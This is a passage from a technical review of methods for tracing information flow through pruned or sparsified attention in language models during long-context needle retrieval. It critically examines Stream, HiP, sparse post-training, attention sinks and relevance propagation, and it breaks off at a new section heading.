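A context of 100,000 tokens has 3,125 blocks of 32 tokens. With k = 6, the search computes at most 144 block scores for each query block (12 rounds of 12), while an exhaustive comparison would compute up to 3,125. The lists contain 18,750 block numbers per head. At four bytes per number, the lists for all 272 heads take about 20 MB.

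Much of this saving comes from grouping tokens into blocks rather than from pruning. Storing one value for every pair of blocks would take 5.3 GB for all heads, a thousandth of the original 5.44 TB. A researcher could calculate these values by averaging the exact attention weights for one pair of blocks at a time, but the computing time would still grow with the square of the context length. Averaging can also hide a single strong link. If one pair of tokens has a weight of 0.5 and the other 1,023 token pairs in the same pair of blocks have a weight of zero, the average is about 0.0005. Stream avoids this by taking the highest score for each pair of blocks.

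The search also ignores the value vectors. An attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little, can therefore take up one of the k places in many rows.

### How the search can miss the target

The search can lose the target because it never scores most blocks. Suppose a text has 32 blocks, numbered 0 to 31, with the target in block 19, the query in block 31, and k = 2. Block 0 scores high because it contains an attention sink, and block 24 scores high because it is close to the query.

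| Round | Branches | Blocks scored | Branches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7, 8–15, 16–23, 24–31 | 0, 8, 16, 24 | 0–7, 24–31 |
| 2 | 0–3, 4–7, 24–27, 28–31 | 0, 4, 24, 28 | 0–3, 28–31 |
| 3 | 0–1, 2–3, 28–29, 30–31 | 0, 2, 28, 30 | 0–1, 30–31 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 30, 31 | 0, 1, 30, 31 | 0, 31 |

The search discards the target's branch in the first round because block 16 scored low. Block 19 might have had the highest score, but it was not among the 10 of 32 blocks that the search scored. A larger k makes the search less likely to discard the target's branch, and at k = 16 the first round would score every block.

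The search also depends on which key represents each branch. In *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention*, a later version of the HiP paper, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) used the center key instead of the first. They had measured attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B and found that nearby keys tend to have similar scores, while the differences spread more widely as the distance between keys grows. Assuming this pattern holds, they prove that, of two branches, the one whose center key scores higher is more likely to contain the best key.

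The proof doesn't hold when the first key represents each branch, because a target late in its branch can be closer to the next branch's representative than to its own. If the target were in block 23, it would be seven blocks from its own representative, block 16, but only one from the next, block 24. With center blocks, block 19 or 20 would represent blocks 16–23, and the search would probably have kept the target. Stream appeared later but uses the first-block rule of 2024.

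Lee and colleagues also report that HiP's choices are almost random in its last few rounds, when the remaining candidates are neighbors with similar scores. They tried keeping all the tokens in a range of 16 or 32 around each final choice. On LongBench, a set of long-document question-answering and summarization tasks, this raised performance from 92.4% of the dense model's to 97.5% and 97.9%, respectively. But it also made processing the prompt about twice as slow, so they left it out. Stream's 32-token blocks have a similar effect because the search stops before it has to choose between neighboring tokens.

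Even with center keys, HiP loses information in very long texts. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to find a five-digit passkey in a long run of repeated sentences, with each query limited to about 1,000 keys. Lee and colleagues report accuracy of 100% at 32,000 tokens, 68.2% at 64,000 and 32.7% at 128,000, while the dense model scored 100% at all three lengths. A thousand keys are more than enough for a five-digit number, so the limit is unlikely to be the problem. Accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose to 68.0% when the researchers also kept whole columns and diagonals of the attention pattern, chosen from a snapshot of the attention scores. This suggests that the tree search had missed important keys.

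On RULER, with about 2,000 keys per query, the pruned model scored 90.0% at 16,000 tokens, close to the dense model's 91.6%. At 128,000 tokens, the pruned model scored 21.1% and the dense model scored 77.0%.

A miss may cause the pruned model to give a wrong answer, which the researcher will notice. But the model may still answer correctly because another head or route delivered the information. The trace then omits a route that the dense model used, and the researcher can't detect the omission from the output.

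One way to check for such omissions is to run the search several times with slightly different split points and combine the masks. Lee and colleagues tried this in the 2024 version of HiP. The combined mask filled in lines of attention that a single search had missed, and the model predicted text better. Someone using Stream could do the same and see whether new routes appear. In needle tests, an even simpler check is to compute the target block's score directly for every query block. This adds one block score per row and shows exactly where the search went wrong.

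Several newer methods for faster attention also try to select chunks more accurately. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* attributes the gap between existing chunk-based methods and full attention to inaccurate selection, and proposes training the model to select chunks as it learns to predict text. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) also aims to learn the tree's structure, and notes that such a search works only if each branch's summary captures what is relevant in that branch. In *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, Xiong, Zou and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and predict which chunks matter, then refine the prediction to individual tokens. Their approach would suit tracing best, because retraining would change the model that the trace is meant to explain.

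### Choosing how much to keep

Rosser and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest k that still lets the model work, since a smaller mask is easier to interpret. They run the model with masks for a middle value of k and check whether it still produces two correct tokens in a row. If it does, they try a smaller k, and otherwise a larger one. The two tokens must come from the needle for RULER, and match the dense model's output for other text. With 3,125 blocks, the search takes about 12 runs, each taking less time than two ordinary runs.

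Keeping every block restores the dense model, so the search for k always ends with a value that works. If the tree search keeps missing the target, k ends up larger and the mask denser.

Matching two tokens is a weak test, since RULER's answers can be much longer. Rosser and colleagues chose it because they saw no obvious cutoff for acceptable perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. In their ablation, once k was large enough for two tokens to match, any larger k typically reproduced the entire output. This supports using the two-token test, at least for the models and prompts they tried.

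Binary search also requires that if some k works, every larger k does too. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because a different k divides the text into different branches. With 32 blocks, the first round scores block 8 at k = 2, but at k = 3 it scores blocks at about 0, 5, 11, 16, 21 and 26 instead. A larger mask can therefore lack a block that a smaller one contains. The ablation suggests that this seldom affects the output, but it affects any comparison of the masks.

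Pruning also changes the weights of the links that remain. Stream, like HiP, removes links before the softmax, which then distributes all the attention over the rest. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.5 and the target 0.05, and spreads the other 0.45 over thousands of positions. If the mask keeps only the sink and the target, their weights become 0.91 and 0.09. The target now has almost twice its original weight, so a route that contributed little in the dense model may be enough to produce the answer. Pruning can also improve results slightly. In one HiP test on RULER, the model processed the prompt with pruned attention and generated its answer with full attention. At 8,000 tokens it scored 94.6%, compared with 93.8% for the dense model.

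All heads and rows share the same k, so if one head needs six blocks to find the target, every other head also keeps six. Much of the resulting mask may have nothing to do with retrieval. Nawrot and colleagues describe methods that instead let each head keep as many links as it needs to cover a set share of its attention, such as 95%. A tracer built this way would keep few links in a focused head and many in a diffuse one.

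Stream does not prune the first three layers. Lee and colleagues recommended this for HiP because attention in the early layers is spread widely, and pruning it harms the model's predictions. Rosser and colleagues repeated the test for Stream and reached the same conclusion. Leaving these layers dense limits what a trace can show, because information can pass from any block to any later one within them. A relay like the one in the "Anna Oslo" example, where an early layer moves a name one step forward, could take place entirely within these three layers.

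### Results on needles and reasoning

Rosser and colleagues ran the needle tests on Gemma 3 1B, using RULER prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The masks removed 90–96% of attention links, and the model still retrieved two tokens of the needle. In the plots, the needle's column remains visible after pruning. However, each plot shows the head with the most sharply concentrated attention, where one would most expect a visible column, so we can't tell from the plots what happens to the needle's information in a typical head.

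These percentages depend on which block pairs one counts. With 32 blocks and k = 6, the mask keeps 177 of the 528 block pairs the model could use, pruning 66%. Including the pairs that the causal mask already rules out raises the figure to 83%. Both figures are below the 90–96% range, although Stream's plot of attention paths shows successful retrieval at this setting, k = 6 with 1,000 tokens.

They also bear on the claim that Stream's computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, which holds only if k stays the same. At 20,000 tokens, a mask that prunes 96% keeps roughly 12 to 25 blocks per row, depending on the counting method. If the masks at 1,000 tokens pruned 90%, they kept only two or three. The text became 20 times longer and k perhaps 7 or 8 times larger, so the computation grew faster than the length but much more slowly than its square.

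Rosser and colleagues measured memory use and running time at different context lengths, block sizes and values of k. Straight lines fitted the memory measurements well, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit). Curves proportional to T log T, where T is the number of tokens, fitted the times less well (average 0.73). They say their code is slower than they would like because they haven't optimized it for specific hardware. They describe the approach as suitable for a million tokens, but their retrieval results only go up to 20,000.

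Rosser and colleagues also applied Stream to long chains of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues had earlier identified "thought anchors", steps in a solution that strongly influence what follows, partly by looking for heads that concentrate attention from later text on a few sentences. Rosser and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B, using 32-token blocks instead of sentences. They used ten math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

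In traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, Stream removed 97–99% of links, and the model still produced the next two tokens correctly. The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full patterns. Blocks that attracted a lot of attention in the full pattern still stood out. The researchers had GPT-4o label each block by its role in the solution. The problem statement and the final answer received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues attribute this partly to attention sinks at the start and the tendency to attend to nearby text at the end. In longer traces, attention also peaked at planning, expressions of uncertainty and self-checking, while calculation dominated in shorter ones.

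The two-token test is much weaker here than in the needle tests. A needle's digits can come only from the needle, but the next two words of a fluent solution often follow from the sentence before. A mask that removes 99% of links at 10,000 tokens leaves each row with at most about three blocks, or roughly 100 tokens. The model can still continue the sentence with this mask, but that is little evidence that the distant anchors in the mask influenced the solution.

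Choosing the heads also takes more computation than the search itself. Rosser and colleagues selected them by averaging the full attention pattern over blocks, which still requires computing attention between every pair of tokens. Different heads stood out at different text lengths, and the researchers say these heads became harder to identify as the text grew. They call for further research to support these results.

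### Why late targets suffer

Rosser and colleagues varied the needle's depth under pruning and found that retrieval of early needles remained successful as the text grew, while retrieval of late needles began to fail above 8,000 tokens. This differs from the common pattern, in which language models miss needles in the middle of a long text.

They attribute this to the fixed k. The causal mask gives later rows more candidates, but every row can keep at most k links. With 32 blocks and k = 6, the first six rows lose nothing, the 12th loses half its links, and the last keeps only 6 of 32. They propose varying k from row to row to fix this.

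This explanation is incomplete. The output position is always in the last row, so a direct read from that row is pruned as heavily for an early needle as for a late one. The difference must come from relays. Many lightly pruned rows after an early needle can pick up its content and pass it on, but only a few heavily pruned rows lie between a late needle and the output. The search may also favor early needles. It always scores block 0, and if that block contains an attention sink, the search keeps returning to the start of the text and scores other blocks there too. Rosser and colleagues didn't test these two possibilities separately.

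It is also unclear how strongly they pruned the model in this experiment. They control k with a parameter s between 0 and 1 and write that a larger s means more pruning. Their equation has the opposite effect:

k = ⌊1 + (T/b − 1) · s⌋

Here b is the block size, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 8,192 tokens in blocks of 32, s = 0.1 gives k = 26 and s = 0.9 gives k = 230. Since k is the number of blocks each row keeps, a larger s prunes less, so either the description or the equation must be wrong. Late needles failed at s = 0.1 and above. At s = 0.1, the model may have kept about a tenth of the blocks in its last row, or about nine tenths. The bias against late needles appears under both readings, but it is unclear how much pruning it takes to cause it.

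Nawrot and colleagues tested six other sparse attention methods on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and also concluded that a fixed budget is a poor choice. They found that longer texts tolerate a higher percentage of pruning. As texts get longer, however, a fixed budget can raise the actual percentage faster than the tolerable one. This is compatible with HiP's poor results at 128,000 tokens, where a fixed budget of 2,000 keys means pruning more than 98%.

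### Training the model to attend to less

Instead of searching a dense pattern for its most important links, one can train the model to use fewer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every link of a finished model and continue its training. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key:

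P(gate from i to j is open) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each head multiplies its attention weights by the gates after the softmax, so closing one link doesn't increase the others, as it would in Stream. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates on the condition that the model's prediction error stays below a limit. When the error is under the limit, the pressure to close gates increases, and when it is over, the pressure eases.

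Draye and colleagues argue that gating links is better suited to interpretation than keeping the top k links of a finished model. A small k removes links the model needs, a large k leaves too many to make sense of, and every query gets the same number of links. With gates, a head with nothing to contribute can close all its gates. In GPT-2, 0.22% of links remained open, an average of less than one per query, and prediction error rose from 3.48 to 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained open, and the error rose from 2.25 to 2.29.

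The resulting circuits are much smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer links. Attention to the first token also almost disappeared in the later layers of the sparse GPT-2, which removes one of the main distractions in a path plot.

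Most of these experiments used short texts, with 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. To test longer ones, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens. About 0.4% of the sparse model's links were active, but it scored about the same as the dense model on needle retrieval (0.919 vs. 0.918) and passkey retrieval (0.922 vs. 0.925). They call this preliminary evidence and consider interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open problem. If 0.4% of links were also active at 100,000 tokens, each head would have up to 40 million active links. A list of these for 272 heads would take about 44 GB at four bytes per link, and it would record links between single tokens instead of blocks.

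Sparse training avoids the misses of a tree search, because the model computes every gate and a closed gate passes nothing. But it takes one week on an H100 graphics processor for GPT-2 and two for OLMo, which is far more compute than the dozen or so runs that Stream needs. It also changes the model being studied. Draye and colleagues compared the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and found that only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. Of the individual links, 5–10% matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. They regard this as expected, since the aim is to reorganize the computation into a simpler form. Still, a path in the sparse model is weak evidence for the same path in the original, and if the original fails to retrieve a fact, the sparse version may fail for a different reason or not fail at all.

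## How is a plot comparing successful and failed retrieval built, and what does it show?

A trace of a single run can suggest how a model found a fact, but explaining a failure also requires a failed run for comparison. Rosser and colleagues produced one by pruning more heavily. They gave Gemma 3 1B a 1,000-token RULER prompt with the needle about halfway through. The model retrieved the needle when every block of queries kept six blocks of keys (k = 6), but not when every block kept three (k = 3). Their plot shows, for this one prompt, the links in the successful run that were missing from the failed run.

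### From two masks to one plot

The prompt fills 31 blocks of 32 tokens and a quarter of another. Stream pads it to 32 blocks, numbered here from 0 to 31. The needle is in block 15 or 16, or straddles the two. Block 31 holds the output position and the seven tokens before it. The plot then takes five steps:

1. Run the model with k = 6. Each head's mask has a 1 for every pair of blocks that Stream keeps and a 0 for every pair it drops.
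2. Run the model on the same prompt with k = 3 and collect the masks again.
3. Subtract the k = 3 masks from the k = 6 masks, head by head and layer by layer. A 1 now marks a link that only the successful run had.
4. Draw a node for every block in every layer and an edge for every such link, leading from the block that a head reads to the block that reads it.
5. Color edges red if they lie on a path from the needle to the output, and blue otherwise. Weight each edge by its block score in the k = 6 run.

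Each node represents the residual streams of 32 tokens, so a red edge out of block 15 may carry information from the needle or from the filler text around it. Similarly, an edge into block 31 may end at a token just before the output position.

The block score appears to be the highest dot product that Stream's search uses to rank blocks. Stream computes it before the softmax, so it isn't comparable between heads. Suppose one head scores six blocks, including the needle's, at 9 each, while a second head scores the needle's block at 5 and five other blocks at 0. If we treat each block as a single key, the needle gets 17% of the attention in the first head and 97% in the second, yet the plot would give more weight to the first head's edge.

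### Two routes and a sink

Rosser and colleagues write that the needle's information "appears to travel along two paths to the output", one through blocks 18 and 19 and the other through the last few blocks of the prompt. They also see high attention to early tokens where the needle's information enters the output block. They compare this to an attention sink and suggest that it may prevent over-mixing, in which information from many tokens blurs together.

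Information could plausibly travel through the last blocks, because they contain RULER's question. Question tokens could attend to the needle with the matching key, and the output position could then get the result from those tokens. But heads also tend to attend to nearby text whatever the task, so strong links among the last blocks would be unsurprising in any prompt.

Blocks 18 and 19 (tokens 576 to 639) are harder to explain because they contain filler text shortly after the needle, which has no designed role in retrieval. A transformer can still use such positions to relay information, so the route may be real, but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether the preference for these positions comes from the model or from the search.

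The causal mask prevents information about a needle in block 15 from reaching blocks 0 to 14, so the early tokens in those blocks cannot be part of either route. If attention to those blocks helps retrieval, it must do so by limiting what else the output block takes in.

### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks limit how much vectors from different positions blend. Every attention layer blends these vectors, and with enough layers or a long enough text, they can become too similar for later layers to distinguish. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token avoids this because the value vector there is short, as it is at BERT's [SEP] marker, and adds little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors at the first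 token. The keys there are short too, but they attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

The argument uses the path sums of attention rollout for a different purpose. Barbero and colleagues consider how much the final vector at position j changes when someone slightly changes the input vector at position i. They prove an upper limit:

sensitivity of j to i ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ᾱ(L) · … · ᾱ(1)

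The sum covers every path from i to j through the L layers. Each ᾱ is the attention weight of one step, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual stream when the step stays at the same position. C limits how much any single layer can amplify a change. The proof treats attention weights as fixed, so it omits any effect a change has by redirecting attention.

If every head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and splits the remaining 0.2 in the proportions it previously used for all its attention, a direct read of the needle has a fifth of its earlier weight, and a path with two attention steps has a twenty-fifth. Sinks therefore weaken relayed routes more than direct ones, which limits the spread of irrelevant information but could also weaken a useful relay.

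To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the special token marking the start of the text, and the attention patterns became smoother. However, removing this token can damage a model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the token always in first place, removing it cut the share of heads with an attention sink from 91% to nearly zero and raised prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma experiment may therefore compare a working model with a badly disrupted one.

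Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many, and prediction error was similar across the models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Both trends match the theory's predictions, but larger models and longer texts could also favor sinks for other reasons.

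A sink can also work as an off switch. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe if the previous token was one, and to the beginning-of-text marker otherwise. Its value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the marker, so the head adds almost nothing unless the previous token was an apostrophe.

This makes Rosser and colleagues' explanation reasonable in general, but their plot is poorly suited to showing it. A strong sink at the first token should be among the top three blocks as well as the top six, so it would be in both masks and disappear in the subtraction. The k = 3 search missed any remaining edges to early blocks or ranked them lower, and they may not be sinks. One could test whether these edges are connected to over-mixing by removing them from the k = 6 run and measuring whether a small change elsewhere in the prompt then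 spreads further.

### Effects of subtracting the masks

The causal mask allows 528 block pairs, of which each head keeps 177 at k = 6 and 93 at k = 3. Subtracting the smaller mask from the larger would leave 84 links if the larger contained all of the smaller, and 159 if they overlapped as little as possible. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers of four heads each. If the first three layers stay dense, as Rosser and colleagues recommend, the other 92 heads together have between 7,728 and 14,628 links that only the successful run kept. Losing any one of these links, or some combination, might have caused the failure.

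The masks need not be nested because a different k makes the search divide the text differently and because pruning changes the inputs to later layers. Layer 4 receives the same vectors in both runs, since every layer before it is dense, so its masks differ only because of the search. But its output differs between the runs, so layer 5 computes different queries and keys, and the differences can grow from there. A link in layer 20 may be missing at k = 3 because retrieval had already gone wrong in layer 8, and it would look the same in the plot as a link whose loss caused the failure.

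Subtraction also removes much of what a reader needs to follow a path. If a path has five edges and the failed run lacks only one, the other four are in both masks and cancel out. Only the missing edge remains, with nothing to connect it to the needle or the output. The plot may or may not mark that edge in red, depending on whether the coloring comes before or after the subtraction, which the published description doesn't specify. The dense layers cancel out completely, so if a position just after the needle picks up the needle's content in layer 2, that step leaves no edge in the difference.

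The graph has no edges for the residual stream either. A block can attend to the needle in layer 5 and carry the information in its residual stream until the output block attends to that block in layer 20. Because the graph includes only attention, it connects these two steps only if the block also attends to itself in each of the 14 layers between them. The subtraction also removes these links from the block to itself wherever both runs have them.

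Finally, the plot leaves out links that were present only at k = 3, which have a value of −1 after subtraction. Some of these links could matter. With only three blocks selected per row, an irrelevant block gets a larger share of the attention than it would among six. The failure might then come from attending to irrelevant blocks as well as from being unable to attend to relevant ones.

Two further runs would make the plot easier to interpret. If the model also fails at k = 5, comparing that run with k = 6 would leave as few as 27 links per head, because a mask with k = 5 keeps 150. Comparing two successful runs, such as k = 6 and k = 9, would show how much the masks differ when the answer stays the same. If blocks 18 and 19 also stood out in that comparison, we could learn little about failure from them.

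### Blocks that the search scores early

The search may also explain why blocks 18 and 19 stand out. Because it scores only the first block of each half-branch, it reaches some blocks later than others. With 32 blocks and fractions rounded down, these are the earliest rounds in which it can score each one:

| Block | Possible role | k = 6 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Needle | Round 3 | Round 1 |
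| 16 | Needle | Round 1 | Round 3 |
| 18 | Relay | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| 19 | Relay | Round 2 | Round 3 |

If the search can score a block only in round 3, the scores of other blocks determine whether its branch survives the first two rounds. At k = 6, every row that can attend to block 18 scores it immediately, but at k = 3, a row scores it only if block 15 has already ranked in the top three. Blocks 18 and 19 are therefore easier to find in the successful run even if they aren't especially useful to any head, so subtraction would emphasize them.

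The needle's own position has a similar effect, since a shift of one block could change which run finds it more easily. If the needle is in block 16, the successful run scores it first and the failed run may never reach it, whereas the failed run has the advantage if the needle is in block 15. The description "about halfway" is too imprecise to show which case applies.

These rounds depend on the plot numbering its blocks from 0 and on how the code rounds, so they don't prove that the relay is an artifact. A simple test would be to add two blocks of filler at the start of the prompt and remove two from the end of the haystack. If the relay comes from the text, it should move to blocks 20 and 21. If it stays at 18 and 19, the search or the position is responsible.

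### Why a connecting path is almost guaranteed

Rosser and colleagues also plot each run separately, without subtraction. The captions describe red paths from the needle to the output in both the successful and the failed run. A connecting path would be a useful sign of success only if failed runs usually lacked one, but in this model they are almost certain to have one.

The three dense layers guarantee a connection because they let any block pass information to any later block. This holds whatever the masks in later layers contain, even at k = 1.

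The pruned layers also connect almost all the blocks. At k = 3, each block can read from up to three others through each of four heads, so it has up to 12 sources in one layer, or 13 including itself, because its own content stays in the residual stream. Each of these has up to 13 sources in the layer below, so there are up to 169 paths across two layers, more than five times the number of blocks in the prompt.

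Heads often pick the same blocks, so the actual number is lower. As a rough baseline, suppose each head picks its blocks at random from those the causal mask allows, and the needle is in block 15.

| | k = 6 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Links kept per head | 177 (34%) | 93 (18%) |
| Output block reads the needle's block directly in a given layer | 56% | 33% |
| A path connects them within two layers | Over 99% | 96% |

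The two settings differ clearly for a direct read but hardly at all once a relay is possible. Even a very repetitive attention pattern would allow a relay from block 15 to block 31. If every head kept only the first block, the query's own block and the one before it, information would move forward one block per layer and reach block 31 in 16 of the model's 23 pruned layers.

Reachability therefore explains little about why retrieval failed at k = 3. A path can exist but carry almost none of the needle's information, because each step mixes it with information from other blocks. A useful comparison would measure how much of the needle's information each path carries, or how many attention steps separate the needle from the output, because the two settings differ most in direct reads of the needle.

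### Layers that cannot reach far back

The random baseline also ignores the sliding windows in most of Gemma 3's layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the layers repeat in cycles of five local layers, which use the window, followed by one global layer. The 1B model has 26 layers, so layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 are global and the other 22 are local. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the same global layers, plus layer 30, for Gemma 3 4B.

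Whether this matters depends on the window size. The released 1B model has a window of 512 tokens, which in each local layer rules out the 120 block pairs (of 528) that are more than 16 blocks apart. These include the output block's pairs with blocks 0 to 14. The 1,024-token window that Google DeepMind gives for the family would cover the entire prompt and rule out no pairs.

This puts the needle almost at the edge of the window. The output position is the 1,000th token, so in a local layer it can attend to tokens 489 to 1,000. A needle at token 500 is just inside that range, and one that ends at token 480 is outside it. Moving the needle back by a sentence could therefore remove the direct read in 22 of the 26 layers, leaving it in only four. Either step of the route through blocks 18 and 19 can still take place in any layer, because these blocks are close enough to both the needle and the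 output.

The window also allows a simple check of the sink-like edges. The output block can attend to the first blocks of the prompt only in layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. Stream takes the model's attention mask as an input, so its masks should respect this limit. An edge from block 0 to the output block in layer 20, for example, would mean that the masks contain a link the original model cannot use.

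### Comparisons that could explain more

Rosser and colleagues state that they make no causal claims with Stream, and that it doesn't account for the residual stream and feed-forward layers. They add that the true validation of the method would be a new discovery made with it. Their comparison is also narrower than its title of successful versus unsuccessful retrieval might suggest. The model fails at k = 3 because pruning removed some of its links, so the plot can at most identify links that this model needed under pruning. A dense model that misses a needle still has all its links, so its failure must have another cause.

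Other pairs of runs would answer other questions.

| Comparison | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, two pruning levels | Links whose loss may break retrieval in a pruned model | Not a natural failure, and pruning changes every later layer |
| Matched prompts, one of which the dense model fails | How routes differ in natural failures | The prompts differ in other ways |
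| Same needle, moved | How position affects the route | Distances and available links change too |
| Same position, different needle | Where the needle's content travels | Both runs may succeed |

Comparing matched prompts comes closest to addressing why models fail. A researcher could run the dense model on many prompts with the same length, needle depth and number of distractors, then compare the paths of the failures as a group with those of the successes. A single pair is not enough, because the plot would also include differences caused by the prompts' wording. Even a consistent difference across hundreds of prompts would only be a correlation. Weak attention to the needle could cause the failure, or something earlier in the model could cause both. Cutting or restoring the links that differ would help to separate these possibilities.

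Moving the needle keeps the wording the same, so it is useful for studying failures at particular depths. But a late needle has fewer positions after it that could act as relays, and in a model like Gemma 3 it may fall within the local attention window. Subtracting the masks block by block would mostly show that the needle had moved. The researcher would have to align the two plots by distance from the needle and compare them with prompts in which a neutral sentence moves by the same amount.

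Replacing the needle allows the tightest control. The magic number might be 12345 in one prompt and 67890 in the other, with every other token the same. This comparison needs patching because the heads would probably attend to nearly the same places in both prompts. Subtracting one prompt's masks from the other's would then leave very little, even though the routes carry different numbers.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, provide a model for such an experiment. They trained transformers to follow a set of objects through a series of reshuffles, then changed only the first reshuffle to get a corrupted version of the same sequence. While the model processed the corrupted version, they restored the original internal states at one layer for all positions up to a chosen point. They measured how far this moved the prediction back toward the original answer:

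restored share = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(original) − D(corrupted))

D is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If D is 4 in the original run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the restored share is 0.75. Li and colleagues repeated this for every layer and cutoff, which showed them when the information that decided the answer had moved to later positions.

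The same procedure could test the proposed relay in Gemma 3 1B. The researcher would run the prompt with 67890 and restore the states of blocks 0 to 17 from the 12345 run, one layer at a time. In early layers, this should bring back 12345, because the number is still at the needle. If restoring blocks 0 to 17 fails at some layer where restoring blocks 0 to 19 still works, blocks 18 and 19 hold information that the answer depends on. If the two cutoffs give the same result in every layer, the test provides no evidence that the route through those blocks contributes to the answer.

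## What does tracing a wrong answer against the right one show?

Researchers can make a working model fail by pruning it, but when the dense model itself gives a wrong answer, there is no matching successful run to compare against. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study these natural failures using only the failed run. At the position where the model goes wrong, they compare the token it wrote with one that would have been right, and trace what made the model prefer the wrong token.

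### Subtracting the right token's score

A logit is the score a model gives a token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The quantity that Tan and colleagues explain is the difference between two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right) = h · (u(wrong) − u(right))

Here h is the final vector at the output position, and u is the vector the model uses to score a token. Suppose a RULER prompt has a distractor needle. The model should answer 12345 but starts to write the distractor's 67890. If each digit is one token, the contributions to the two logits might be:

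| Source | Logit of "6" | Logit of "1" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asking for a number | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Distractor needle | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Target needle | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Explaining the logit of "6" alone would make the question look like the most important source, even though it supports both digits equally. Subtracting one digit's logit from the other's removes the question's contribution, leaving a distractor that favors the wrong digit and a target needle that opposes that digit too weakly.

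The subtraction also hides how much each logit changed. The distractor would have the same score of 3.0 if it had lowered the logit of "1" by 3 and left "6" alone. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to trace each logit separately.

### Passing relevance backward

To divide the difference among its sources, Tan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with Δℓ at the output and distributes it backward through the model, one operation at a time. The amount that reaches a token or an internal state is its relevance. For a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

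R(i) = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) R(j)

Here xᵢ is an input, wᵢⱼ is its weight for output j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to that output. If an output of 4 is the sum of 6 and −2, and its relevance is 2, the two inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. LRP therefore tracks inputs that oppose a result, while the information flow routes method sets them to zero.

Transformers also contain operations that aren't linear. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for these:

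- An activation function in a feed-forward network has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance.
- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. The rule treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged.
- When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half the relevance.
- The softmax passes relevance from the attention weights to the scores behind them, using a linear approximation.

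The half that goes to the value leads back to the content the head carried. The other half goes through the softmax to the query and key, and so leads back to why the head attended where it did. A path built from attention weights alone contains neither the content nor the reasons the head attended there.

The softmax rule works less well for heads that attend sharply. It gives the score of position i a relevance of

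R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(αᵢ) − αᵢ · Σⱼ R(αⱼ))

where s is a score and α an attention weight. Suppose the scores are 4, 1 and 1, the highest-scoring position's weight has a relevance of 2, and the other weights have none. The high score then receives 0.72 and the others −0.09 each, and the approximation absorbs the rest. If the high score is 10 instead of 4, it receives only 0.005. The weight is then so close to 1 that a small change in the score would hardly affect it. For a head that has locked onto a needle, the trace can show what the head carried but very little about why it attended there.

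A trace that includes the feed-forward networks can identify where stored knowledge enters an answer. Achtibat and colleagues gave the model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completes with "Arctic". They used relevance to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model said that ice bears live in a candy store. Tracing attention alone could have shown which words the model used, but not these neurons.

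### How reliable are the scores?

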